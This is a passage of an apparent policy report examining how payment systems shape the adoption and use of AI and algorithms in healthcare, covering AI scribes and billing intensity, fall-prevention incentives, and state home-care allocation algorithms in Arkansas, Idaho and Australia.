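Insurers seldom pay a hospital for using AI. They pay for the visit, scan or stay, and the hospital buys software with that money. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) argues that hospital technology budgets are too small to cover many new tools. Hospitals therefore tend to choose AI that brings in money over AI that mainly helps patients.

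### What earns back the cost

When an insurer pays fee-for-service for a doctor's visit, the fee rises with the complexity of the visit, which is graded on a scale that goes up to level 5. Software pays for itself if it lets the doctor fit in more visits or bill them at a higher level.

Once she is an inpatient, Medicare and many private insurers pay the hospital a fixed amount per admission, based on her diagnoses. Suppose the payment is $8,000 for pneumonia and $11,000 if her record also shows a serious complication. The hospital gets the same amount whether she stays four days or seven. Software that finds the complication in her record earns the hospital another $3,000, and software that gets her home sooner frees a bed. Software that made her stay less frightening would earn it nothing. Amol Navathe, a former vice chair of the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, told Penn LDI,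 a health policy institute, that these fixed prices already include AI-assisted care. Medicare's temporary add-on payment is an exception, but only products that add substantial costs qualify, which may encourage developers to charge more.

An AI tool can also save a hospital money by preventing events that lead to Medicare penalties. Medicare cuts payments by up to 3% for hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days, and by 1% for the quarter of hospitals with the worst record on certain infections and injuries. It does not penalize a hospital if a patient's legs get weaker during her stay.

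Some sellers tie their income to these returns. Jain and colleagues describe contracts in which the seller gets a base fee plus a share of the extra revenue from better coding, or a share of the readmission penalties the hospital avoids. A seller with a share of coding revenue has a reason to make patients look as sick as the rules allow, or even sicker than the rules allow.

AI note-taking software was among the first tools to spread. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), the report of another closed-door workshop, cites a survey in which every large health system had adopted AI for clinical documentation. Health systems adopted it partly for money and partly because doctors dislike typing notes at night. Several studies have found less burnout among doctors who use the software.

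### Fuller notes and bigger bills

An AI scribe listens to a visit and drafts the note, and coding software reads the note and suggests what to bill. Bobby DuPre, a medical information chief at the health system FMOL Health, explained to Advisory Board (2026) how this raises bills without anyone lying. A tired doctor often writes just enough to justify a level 3 visit. The scribe writes down everything, and the fuller note may support level 4 or 5.

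The best evidence on doctors' billing comes from the University of California San Francisco (UCSF). Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, analyzed 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted a scribe, and compared how billing changed over time for adopters and non-adopters. Each week, adopters gained 1.81 relative value units, the units Medicare uses to price doctors' work, and saw 0.80 more patients. UCSF puts these increases at 5.8% and 2.8%. So roughly half the extra billing came from seeing more patients and the rest from billing more for each one, although the estimate for patient numbers is imprecise. Insurers didn't deny more of the adopters' claims.

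The gain is worth $3,044 per physician a year at Medicare rates. PHTI cites $1,004 per clinician a month, or about $12,000 a year, from a health system's results that the scribe company Suki publicized. The two figures measure revenue differently, but a hospital that budgeted for the larger one might press its doctors to make up the difference. The UCSF doctors chose whether to use the scribe, and the study can't show whether they provided more care, described the same care better or exaggerated it.

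Scribes also record more diagnoses. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites a Texas cancer practice where the average rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. Under fee-for-service, the extra detail can support a higher fee for the doctor. In Medicare Advantage, it mainly raises the plan's income, much as insurers' own searches for diagnoses do, and the doctor gains only if the plan shares the money.

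Trends across whole health systems are harder to interpret. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* looked at six systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 13 to 20 percentage points. But the analysis had no comparison group, scribes spread mostly late in that period, and the rules for choosing a billing level changed in 2021.

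### The anemia codes

For hospital stays, the most detailed accusation comes from insurers. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analyzed claims from Blue Cross Blue Shield plans with about 62 million members. In the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in three years, compared with a rise of 4.2 points at other hospitals.

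They then looked at anemia after childbirth, which can move a mother's stay into a more expensive category. Hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest recorded it in 4.0% of maternity admissions in 2022 and 12.3% in early 2025. Blood transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer audited a hospital system where the diagnosis had grown especially fast and found that fewer than 20% of the cases it checked met the clinical criteria for anemia.

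The audit is damaging for that hospital system, but the wider comparison is weaker. Many women with mild anemia need iron rather than blood, so transfusion data leave out much of the treatment. The fast-growing hospitals also started at about half the rate of the others (7.9%), so some of them may have been catching up before they overshot. Wennberg and colleagues also didn't know which hospitals used AI, so they inferred its role from the timing and from press releases.

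The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) has since published larger figures, estimating that $2.3 billion in national spending "may be tied to" aggressive coding with AI. A newer analysis put the cost to its own plans at $942 million over two years (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Razia Hashmi, BCBSA's vice president of clinical affairs, thought exaggerated coding was the more likely explanation but acknowledged that "there may be an element of correct coding there" (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

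### Insurers cut, hospitals object

Insurers have begun to pay less for the same codes. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began reducing many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the notes clearly supported the higher one. Some other insurers compare doctors with peers who have similar patients. PHTI reports that several plans paused or withdrew such policies after doctors and state regulators objected, and that legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills to restrict automated cuts.

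Hospitals reply that the notes are more complete and the patients sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that a standard measure of how ill inpatients are rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024, partly because easier cases had moved to outpatient clinics. That measure is based on the diagnosis codes that insurers dispute, so it can't settle the argument. The association has a stronger case when it complains that some insurers cut payments without reading the records, yet describe their members as very sick when their own income depends on it.

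Some randomized evidence supports the hospitals. In a trial published in the journal NEJM AI, AI-written notes made the diagnosis codes on bills more accurate, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. But GAO found few independent studies of accuracy and noted that some tools don't keep the recordings, so nobody can check the note against what the patient said.

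Accurate notes can still raise spending for no benefit. Suppose an insurer set its prices when doctors recorded only two-thirds of the complexity they dealt with. If every doctor now records all of it, the insurer pays more for identical care. Trilliant Health puts the difference between neighboring billing levels at $10 to $40, so a patient who pays 20% of the bill would owe $2 to $8 more for the same visit billed one level higher. PHTI's participants generally favored lowering prices to compensate. That would be fair to hospitals that use the software but would hurt those that don't, which are disproportionately small, rural and independent.

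The patient benefits if a diagnosis added by the software leads to treatment. If the software finds that the woman with pneumonia is malnourished, for example, the hospital can send a dietitian. A hospital could count how many of the added diagnoses led to treatment, but its payment for the admission is the same whether or not treatment follows.

### Getting patients out of bed and into appointments

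A fixed payment per admission also rewards short stays. Medicare introduced this kind of payment in 1983. In a large study by the research organization RAND, Katherine Kahn, Jacqueline Kosecoff and colleagues reported in 1990 that the average stay had fallen by about a quarter, with no rise in deaths within 30 days. But the share of patients who went home in an unstable condition, for example with a fever or a new irregular heartbeat, rose from about 10% to 15%. The readmission penalty, which began in 2012, partly offsets the incentive to shorten stays, because a hospital may lose money if a patient leaves too early and comes back.

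Discharge models predict which patients could leave soon. In 2018, Alvin Rajkomar and colleagues described how data scientists at the University of Chicago's hospital planned to use one to assign case managers to patients predicted to leave early, to prevent delays. Adding ZIP codes made the predictions more accurate, but it would also have sent the case managers mostly to patients from whiter and richer neighborhoods, who tended to leave sooner anyway. The team noticed the problem while developing the model.

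A hospital could use the same forecast the opposite way and send the case manager to the man who is well enough to leave but has nobody at home to help him up the stairs. He needs the help more, though freeing his bed takes more work.

Clinics face a similar choice when they use models that predict who will miss an appointment. Suppose two patients each have a 60% chance of turning up, and a visit brings in $100. The clinic expects $60 per slot if it books them separately and $120 if it books both into one slot. A phone call might raise one patient's chance of coming to 65%, which adds $5 in expected fees, about what the call costs. On visit fees alone, double-booking is much better. But there is a 36% chance that both patients come, and then one waits or both get a rushed visit.

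Patients whom a model marks as likely to miss appointments often lack a car, paid time off or childcare. If a clinic double-books them, those who do come get the most crowded slots. Michele Samorani and colleagues found in a study of real appointment data that a standard scheduling method made Black patients wait about 30% longer than others. When they changed the method to minimize the wait of whichever racial group waited longest, the gap almost disappeared with little loss of efficiency.

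In 2020, Sara Murray and colleagues at UCSF argued that clinics should not use such predictions to double-book patients and should offer them help instead. MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland, tested that approach in a randomized trial. Staff phoned patients whom a model had identified as likely to miss their appointments. About 33% of them missed their appointments, compared with 36% of similar patients who got only the usual reminders. The gain was larger among Black patients. A clinic that earns only from visits might not bother making calls for such a modest improvement. Under capitation, the calls are more likely to pay for themselves, because a missed diabetes check can lead to an expensive hospital stay.

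### Who pays for a fall

Since October 2008, Medicare has refused to pay extra for certain injuries that happen in the hospital, including fractures from falls. If a patient admitted for pneumonia falls and breaks her hip, the hospital still gets its payment for pneumonia, but the fracture can't move her stay into a higher-paying category. Falls that cause fractures also count toward a 1% penalty that began in 2014.

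Sharon Inouye, Cynthia Brown and Mary Tinetti warned in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2009 that the rule could lead hospitals to keep older people in bed. Suppose, for example, that letting the woman walk adds 0.2 percentage points to her risk of a fracture that would cost the hospital $20,000. Keeping her in bed then saves the hospital $40 on average. Suppose also that five days in bed give her a one-in-ten chance of going home unable to walk alone. The hospital pays nothing for that, so a system tuned only to the hospital's costs would restrain her whenever doing so cost less than $40. Similarly, an operator who ignores the burden of waking someone will set a lower alert threshold.

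The harm from staying in bed is well documented. In a 2009 study, Brown and colleagues put motion sensors on 45 older veterans who could walk before they fell ill. The veterans spent 83% of their measured time in the hospital lying down and typically stood or walked for 43 minutes a day. Nicolás Martínez-Velilla and colleagues later ran a trial in Spain with 370 patients, aged 87 on average. Patients who got usual care lost 5 points on a 100-point scale of everyday abilities such as dressing and walking. Those who did supervised exercise twice a day gained about 2 points, and the researchers saw no harm from the exercise.

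### Did the penalty keep people in bed?

A bed alarm sounds when a patient starts to get up. Erin Fehlberg and colleagues compared nurses' practices before and after the 2008 rule and found that the odds of a patient having a bed alarm roughly doubled. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as new beds with built-in alarms, but Inouye and colleagues had feared a change in this direction.

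The alarms don't seem to prevent falls. Ronald Shorr and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 27,672 patients on 16 nursing units of an American hospital, giving half the units training and support to use alarms more. Those units used alarms on 64 of every 1,000 patient-days, compared with about 2 on the others, yet falls, injuries and physical restraint did not differ significantly. However, alarm use was low even on the units that promoted it, and the result is compatible with a reduction in falls of up to 15%.

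The rule also did not clearly prevent injuries. Teresa Waters and colleagues studied 1,381 hospitals and found that two kinds of infection declined faster after Medicare stopped paying for them, but injurious falls did not. Hospitals already knew how to prevent many of those infections, for instance by inserting catheters more carefully, but they had no equally reliable way to prevent falls, so the penalty encouraged anything that looked like prevention.

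Two findings count against a strong version of the argument. Shorr and colleagues followed hospital units for several years after the rule and found that the use of physical restraints, such as belts and wrist ties, declined. Regulators and nursing organizations had been campaigning against restraints, which may have outweighed any financial incentive. The veterans in Brown's study spent most of the day in bed even though their hospital belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which doesn't depend on Medicare payments. Short staffing, fear of lawsuits and the habit of putting sick people to bed would exist without any penalty.

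The direct loss from the 2008 rule was also small, because many patients who fall have other conditions that already put their stay in the higher category. The message managers drew from the rule seems to have mattered more. Barbara King and colleagues interviewed 27 nurses and nursing assistants, who described intense pressure to reach zero falls. Some responded by restricting how much patients moved, partly to protect themselves and their unit from blame. The study is small and relies on self-reports, but it suggests how a minor payment rule could have a large effect on a ward. The evidence supports the view that the penalty encouraged alarms and caution, but it doesn't show that the penalty created the problem or increased the use of physical restraints.

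### Cameras and remote sitters

Hospitals sometimes pay a sitter to stay beside a patient who is confused or likely to fall. A virtual sitter instead watches about a dozen patients on video and speaks to them through a loudspeaker if they try to get up. At $20 an hour, a sitter in the room costs $480 per patient per day, while a virtual sitter watching 12 patients costs $40.

In a 2020 review of research on sitters, Adela Greeley and colleagues found that hospitals introducing video monitoring generally used fewer sitters without an apparent rise in falls, though most of the studies only compared the same hospital before and after the change. This is reasonable evidence that a camera can replace a sitter at lower cost. It is much weaker evidence about patients who would otherwise have had no sitter, for whom the camera adds surveillance.

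AI cameras analyze the video automatically and alert staff. LookDeep Health, an American company that makes them, reported results from 11 hospitals on more than 300 patients at high risk of falling. Its software was good at recognizing people and objects in the room and at telling patients from staff, but somewhat less reliable at judging whether a patient was alone. These abilities are useful, but the results don't show that the cameras reduce falls or injuries. A ward where staff already ignore half the alarms won't necessarily benefit from more accurate ones.

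A voice from the ceiling telling patients to sit down can confine them. Medicare's guidance for nursing home inspectors recognizes that alarms can do this, warning that residents may become afraid to move in case they set one off. A patient with delirium may be terrified by instructions from a stranger she can't see. She may also not know that the camera is there while a nurse washes her.

### Whom the tool protects

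Whether a camera protects the patient or the hospital depends mainly on what staff do when it sends an alert. If a nursing assistant walks a woman to the bathroom, she gets there safely and gets some exercise. If a voice tells her to lie back down, the hospital avoids a fall, but she still needs the bathroom. Telling her to lie down is paternalism if staff believe that bed is the best place for her; otherwise, it is control for the hospital's benefit.

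Hospitals usually count falls per 1,000 patient-days, which doesn't account for how much patients walk. Suppose two wards each have 1,000 patient-days. On the first, patients take 2,000 walks and fall three times. On the second, they take 500 walks and fall twice. The second ward has the better official record, but its patients fall more than twice as often per walk and will probably go home weaker. An AI camera can record how often patients get up as easily as it can sound an alarm, so it could help show this difference if the hospital wanted to measure it.

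Some fall prevention starts with the patient's needs. Patricia Dykes and colleagues tested a program in which nurses work out a prevention plan with patients and their families and post it at the bedside. A plan might say that a man needs his walker and someone's arm to reach the toilet. This gave staff a way to address a patient's risk other than keeping him still. Across 14 units with more than 37,000 patients, falls were 15% lower after the program began and injurious falls were 34% lower. The units weren't randomized as Shorr's were, so the program's true effect may be smaller.

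Since 2025, Medicare has also required hospitals to report whether they have procedures for screening older patients for frailty, including problems with walking, and for acting on the results. A hospital can lose money for failing to file the report, but not for discharging a patient who can no longer walk.

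## The state as funder: care hours, visit tracking and companion robots

States have to divide a limited home care budget among the people who need help, and they increasingly use software to do it. They face this constraint even though they have no shareholders and their officials get no bonus for refusing someone an hour of help, which ought to make them safer funders than insurers that keep what they don't spend.

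### Need, entitlement and budget

A person's need is the help she requires to live safely and reasonably well, such as being lifted out of bed. Her entitlement is what the law obliges the state to provide once she qualifies. The budget is what the state has decided to spend on care for everyone. A woman might need 50 hours of help a week, have no legal right to any of it at home, and get 35 hours because the budget allows no more.

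American law makes this combination fairly common. Medicaid must pay for a nursing home for anyone who qualifies, but states can choose whether to cover most home care. *Calculated Need* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025), a report from the advocacy group Upturn, points out that people who qualify for home care may wait years for it or get too few hours. Home care programs must also cost no more than institutional care would for the same people.

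An assessment algorithm can make a budget decision look like a finding about need. Many such tools sort people into groups and give each group a weight, which shows how much help its members use compared with other groups. The state then chooses how many hours a weight of 1 is worth:

**hours = weight of the person's group × base hours**

Suppose a program has 100 people in each of three groups.

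| Group | Weight | Weekly hours each if the state funds 12,000 in total | Weekly hours each if it funds 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light needs | 1 | 20 | 15 |
| Moderate needs | 2 | 40 | 30 |
| Heavy needs | 3 | 60 | 45 |

Research can support the weights, but the base depends on the budget. If the state cuts the total to 9,000 hours, a woman in the middle group loses 10 hours a week although nothing about her has changed. She learns of the cut after a nurse visits and fills in a long questionnaire, so she will probably think the nurse got an answer wrong. Experts quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) thought such systems tend to hide the policy decisions behind them, partly because policymakers find those decisions hard to make.

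States also use algorithms to decide who qualifies at all, and their criteria differ. Osman and colleagues found that someone who needs limited help with three daily activities, such as dressing and eating, would qualify in New Jersey but would get only three of the nine points required in Washington, DC.

The first draft of Missouri's new algorithm would have disqualified up to 66% of the people then eligible. A later draft would have disqualified 19%, and the state estimated that the version it fully adopted in October 2024 would disqualify 8% to 9%. Osman and colleagues argue that an objective measure of need would have given similar results each time. That is a little unfair, since a first draft can simply be bad. But the state seems to have judged the drafts largely by how many people they cut off, which tests what is politically acceptable. Upturn wants universal home care and opposes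 these algorithms in principle, though its figures for the later versions come from the state and its auditor.

### Arkansas: fixed hours and hidden mistakes

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how much help each disabled person on Medicaid would get at home, up to 56 hours a week for younger adults. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had the full 56. In 2016 an assessor typed her answers into a computer and told her she would get 32, though her condition hadn't improved (Lecher, 2018, *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*).

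The new method came from interRAI, a nonprofit coalition of health researchers. Assessors asked a long list of questions, about 60 of which affected the result. The software scored the answers and used a kind of flowchart to assign each person to a "resource utilization group" with a fixed number of hours, which the assessor couldn't change. For some people, scoring a three instead of a four on one question meant losing dozens of hours a month. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because they were an amputee.

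Arkansas argued that the old system invited favoritism. The worry is reasonable, since two nurses can give different hours to people with the same needs, though the people affected said the state had no evidence of bias. In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that about 4,000 of 8,000 people lost hours. State officials said that many others gained hours, but they hadn't projected the size of the cuts, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Cuts of 40% to 56% were common among the people who sued in state court, who described going without food, lying in soiled clothing and missing treatment (Midpage, 2017).

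The software also contained mistakes, which came to light only in court. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, asked interRAI's president, Brant Fries, to work out one woman's group by hand. The state's lawyer then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The company that installed it had chosen a version that ignored diabetes. Fries later estimated that this had hurt about 19% of the people in the program, but he disputes that it was an error, since New York uses the same version. The company had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours.

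Correcting both problems would still have left each group with fixed hours that nurses couldn't adjust using their own judgment. Fries himself had advised the state to let staff adjust the results and to phase in the changes, and he called what it did instead "really stupid".

Appeals rarely helped. In 2018, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported a legislator's statement that nine of the 281 people who had appealed over two years had won. According to a disability rights lawyer, people could win only by showing that the state's notice was inadequate or that a nurse had recorded their answers wrongly. A doctor's testimony that a patient might die without more help wasn't enough, because the hours followed correctly from the answers.

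In May 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the method until it properly adopted the rule. He found that the state hadn't told the public how significant the change was, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The ruling didn't settle how many hours anyone should have. The state then stopped awarding hours to new people, arguing that the federal government had approved no other method. By the end of August, 1,869 new enrollees were waiting, and some people had gone into institutions. Legal Aid thought the state could have gone back to nurses' judgment.

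Arkansas switched to another assessment in 2019. Nurses employed by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, asked up to about 400 questions (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette). The plaintiffs' lawyers report in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that under the new system, 30% of people in the program were ineligible for any care. They also report that the state later paid almost $500,000 to settle a lawsuit over ending people's care before they could appeal.

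### Idaho: a secret spreadsheet

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for their services. Around 2011 and 2012, many of these budgets fell sharply. One man's dropped from $52,000 to $34,000. His lawyer, Ritchie Eppink, testified that when he asked the state to explain the calculation, it called the method a "trade secret" (*Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, 2023). A court ordered the state to disclose the method, which was a set of formulas in a Microsoft Excel spreadsheet.

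The spreadsheet started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted money for each answer. For one plaintiff, known as K.C., it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made other adjustments. A state employee had derived these amounts by using people's assessments and past spending to predict their future spending. In Obermeyer's study, a similar spending target made Black patients look healthier than they were. If someone had gone without help, the formula could count their lack of spending as a lack of need.

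The data were also very poor. According to Judge Winmill's opinion in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, the state began with 3,512 records and discarded about 37% because they were plainly wrong. Of the rest, about 30% had identity numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems. One record showed a budget of $24 million.

In 2016 Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it violated the constitutional right to due process. The court found that the formulas would never produce an adequate budget for about 15% of people. Staff raised more than 60% of the automated budgets they reviewed, but the department had no written criteria for raising them, and a review depended on someone knowing how to ask for it. Hearing officers could not change a budget on appeal.

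Idaho agreed to build a fair system by 2020, but missed that deadline and a later one in 2022. It wanted to use a commercial assessment whose publisher wouldn't let the people assessed see the manual, and a judge ruled in 2023 that keeping the manual from them would be unconstitutional. In September 2025 the state was still holding meetings about how to choose a new tool, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

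### Australia removes the override

Australia's Support at Home program pays for help such as nursing, cleaning and personal care for older people. An assessor visits the person and enters information into the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels. The health department says this isn't artificial intelligence because it follows published rules, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site. Being given the wrong level affects a person much the same either way.

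Guidance from May 2025 let assessors adjust the tool's results, but they could no longer do so when the program started on November 1, 2025. Officials told a Senate inquiry that the government had decided in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget to remove the override, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The timing suggests that cost played a part, but governments make many decisions while preparing a budget, and ministers may also have wanted people with similar needs to get similar funding.

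In law, a human official still decides each person's level. But an email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) explains that the official must follow the method in the rules. The minister for aged care told Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input". This is true, since the algorithm can't run without the assessor's answers, but it doesn't address the complaint that the assessor can't change the result.

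The old program gave the government some reason to want tighter control. When it ended, its 293,000 members had $4.2 billion in unspent funds, or about $14,000 each, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*. Some may have had more money than they needed, while others may have been saving for an emergency or unable to find a worker.

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for a review have risen nearly sixfold. Publicity and the change of program could explain some of the increase. The government made two concessions in 2026. It created a way to escalate disputed results, and in August it emerged that assessors would be able to reopen and amend an assessment (The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*).

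Editing the answers corrects a wrongly ticked box, but it is a poor substitute for an override. Every answer can be right and the level still too low, for example because the woman's husband does the lifting and has just learned that he needs heart surgery. If no question captures this, the assessor can only accept the result or exaggerate an answer to raise the level. Exaggerated answers would corrupt the data that the department needs to improve the tool, whereas an override with a written reason would show the department where its rules fail.

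In June 2026 the opposition introduced a bill to restore the override (HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026)). An override would cost money if assessors mostly used it to raise funding, as Idaho's reviewers did. The government could limit that cost by auditing assessors who override unusually often.

### Tracking the visit

After deciding how many hours to fund, a state may want proof that someone worked them. The 21st Century Cures Act, passed in 2016, requires states to use electronic visit verification for Medicaid-funded personal care. The system must record the type of service, who gave and received it, the date, the place, and the times it started and ended. Workers usually enter these details in a phone app.

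Electronic visit verification is meant to prevent fraud. The UCSF Health Workforce Research Center's *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers* (2021) traces the requirement to reports in which the health department's Inspector General raised concerns about fraud. Fraud in home care hurts taxpayers and also disabled people, who may spend the day in bed if a worker bills for a morning visit and never comes.

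The time and place of a visit are only loosely related to the care given. A worker who checks in at the right address will pass even if she does nothing for two hours, and one who takes her client to church may trigger a warning by checking out there. DREDF (2018), an American disability rights group, objected that tracking systems typically expected workers to check in from the client's home, although many programs let people use their care hours anywhere, including at work or school.

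For *Electronic Visit Verification*, Mateescu interviewed 20 workers and people receiving care, along with advocates. She found that the tracking made extra work for both the workers and the people receiving care, and weakened the support people depended on. Her later article, *Working against the Clock* (Mateescu, 2024), describes systems that use GPS and biometric identity checks, record the disabled person's habits in detail and restrict where that person goes during the day. The writer Virginia Eubanks told Marketplace, in *An app to track home health care aides has unintended effects*, that some users compared the tracking to house arrest or an electronic ankle monitor.

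The twenty interviews show that a tool for checking workers also tracks their clients, who aren't suspected of anything. Twenty is too few to show how common these problems are, and people with strong complaints may be more willing to talk. States decide much of this. Federal law doesn't require GPS or biometrics, and federal guidance lets states exempt caregivers who live with the person they help. A state could accept "home" or "out" as the location and investigate only unusual bills.

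### Companions that governments buy

States also buy technology to give people something extra, such as company. In 2022 the New York State Office for the Aging announced that it would give more than 800 older people ElliQ, a tabletop robot with a moving, lamp-like head and a screen. ElliQ starts conversations unprompted, suggests exercises and reminds people to take their pills.

In August 2023 the office announced a "95% reduction in loneliness" and more than 30 interactions per user per day. The first figure makes more sense as the share of users who felt that the robot helped than as the amount by which loneliness fell, which would mean it had almost disappeared. The share could be 95% even if each of those users was only slightly less lonely. The second figure comes from usage records, and a robot that starts conversations will produce a lot of interactions.

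The results had no comparison group. People who agree to live with a talking robot are likely to be more open to it than their neighbors, much like the employees who joined the Illinois wellness program. A fairer test would compare ElliQ with something else the office could buy. In 2021 Maninder Kahlon and colleagues reported a randomized trial of 240 people in Texas, most of them older adults who got home-delivered meals. Regular phone calls from briefly trained laypeople made them less lonely within a month. New Yorkers could refuse the robot, and the office asked users whether it helped, but neither shows whether they would rather have had a weekly visitor.

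South Korean local governments use CareCall, a chatbot from the internet company Naver that phones people who live alone. It asks about their meals, sleep and health, and staff check the calls for signs of trouble. Local governments have publicized high satisfaction among users. For a study published in 2023, Eunkyung Jo and colleagues observed focus groups and interviewed 34 people, including users, the staff who monitored the calls, and developers. They found that the calls eased loneliness and reduced the staff's workload. But local governments had bought CareCall to check on people, and some users expected a caller from the government to help them get services, which the chatbot couldn't do.

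Korean welfare agencies also hand out Hyodol, a soft doll that looks like a small child, talks to its owner and can alert a social worker if it detects no movement for a long time. Othelia Lee and colleagues reported in 2023 that isolated older people on low incomes were less depressed after living with one. The study compared the same people before and after, so some of the improvement could have come from the attention of the staff who delivered the doll and checked on them. Some older people grow very fond of the dolls, so a city that gives them out should plan for what happens when one breaks or the funding ends.

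### Sensors in British homes

British councils have bought alarms and home sensors for decades, and these devices have been much better tested. The British government paid for a large randomized trial in Cornwall, Kent and the London borough of Newham. Adam Steventon and colleagues reported in 2013 on 2,600 people with social care needs, some of whom got devices such as fall detectors and bed sensors. Over a year, 46.8% of those with devices went into the hospital, compared with 49.2% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Catherine Henderson and colleagues estimated that the devices cost £297,000 for each additional year of life in good health, roughly ten times what the National Health Service usually considers good value.

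Caroline Sanders and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had refused to join the trial or had left it. Some thought the equipment was for people much sicker than they were, and others feared losing their independence or a service they already liked. A council that surveyed only current users of the equipment would not have heard these concerns.

Several councils, including Dorset and Reading, have since tried systems that learn a person's routine from sensors on doors and appliances, then flag changes. The old trial doesn't show whether these work better. Councils and suppliers tend to report savings, which they estimate by comparing the care a person received with what staff think she would otherwise have needed. If staff expected a woman to enter a care home at £1,000 a week and she stays in her own home for another 40 weeks, the council can claim to have avoided £40,000, less the cost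 of her home care, though nobody can check whether she would have moved.

Sensor data can also affect how much care people get. If sensors on a man's kettle and fridge show that he makes his own breakfast, the council may cancel his morning visit. That could suit him, or it could take away his only conversation that day. If he accepted the sensors to stay safe, he may not expect the council to use the data as evidence that he needs less help.

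### Rural monitoring with temporary money

American states are now buying monitoring on a larger scale. In September, Landi (2026) reported in *States are betting millions on remote monitoring* that states were putting billions into remote monitoring and virtual care to make up for the shortage of rural services. The total includes all kinds of virtual care, so monitoring's share is unclear. A major source is a five-year, $50 billion fund for rural health that Congress created in 2025. The same law made much larger cuts to Medicaid, which pays for home care.

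The grants can cover devices and software, but clinics still need income to pay the staff who read the results. Many clinics get that income by billing Medicare's monitoring codes, and providers warned that proposed limits on those codes could undermine the states' investment. Medicare has since delayed the limit on contractors until 2029, shortly before the rural fund runs out.

States could learn a lot from this spending at little cost. Few will be able to supply monitors to every county at once, so states could choose the order by lottery and compare hospital admissions in early and late counties. They could also ask patients in the early counties whether they would keep the monitor.

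### The case for public funding

Supporters of public funding can point out that nobody profits when a state refuses care. A company in WISeR earns a share of the savings from a denial, while a state agency that cuts one person's hours can spend the money on someone else. Arkansas officials said the combined program introduced in 2016 allowed them to clear a waiting list of 554 people. If some of the hours Tammy Dobbs lost went to someone who had none, that is a better defense of the cut than profit would be. But the state never showed that this had happened, and in 2018 one legislator was still asking whether it had cut current recipients' hours to serve more people.

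A state also has reason to think long term, because it will usually pay for the nursing home if care at home fails. This should discourage it from cutting too far, though perhaps not as much as one would hope. Suppose 50 hours of home help a week costs a state $52,000 a year and a nursing home costs $90,000. Cutting the help to 30 hours saves $20,800 a year if the person stays at home, but costs an extra $38,000 if the cut means she has to move to a nursing home. On average, the state saves money unless the chance of that move is above 35%. If she stays at home but is hungry and in dirty clothes, that adds nothing to the state's costs. And a legislature that must balance this year's budget may ignore the later nursing home bill.

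Public accountability has the most support in these cases. Arkansas officials had to defend their formula to legislators, one of whom, Josh Miller, was paralyzed and had lost care hours himself. Australian officials had to explain the missing override to senators. Few private insurers face anything similar. But holding a state accountable can be slow and expensive. Eppink's team spent over $40,000 on experts and more than 2,000 hours on the Idaho case before it reached a settlement, and the state still lacked a new system nine years later. Individual appeals achieve even less. As Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out, a person who wins gets her own hours back, but the algorithm stays the same for everyone else.

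It is easier to hold a state accountable for a care algorithm before the algorithm is in use. Missouri published its draft algorithm in 2018, and Upturn and a legal aid group tested it on a sample of real assessments while people still had their care. They had learned little from the algorithm's logic alone, so a state that wants useful criticism should also publish how many people would lose care and how many hours each group would get.

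## Consumers, families and advertisers as funders

Supporters of direct payment argue that when the user is the customer, the seller profits by serving the user. A woman who pays $20 a month for a health app can drop it as soon as it stops helping her, which gives its maker a reason to look after her. Tammy Dobbs couldn't replace Arkansas's algorithm with a better one. The app's customer also avoids insurers that want to deny a claim and agencies that have to protect a budget.

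The argument has three premises: the payer is the user, the user can judge quality, and the subscription is the seller's only income. These premises don't hold for much consumer care AI, though they can hold, or come close, for other products. A man who buys an ordinary blood-pressure cuff, for example, can check it against the one at his clinic, and the manufacturer already has his money.

### Monitors that children buy for their parents

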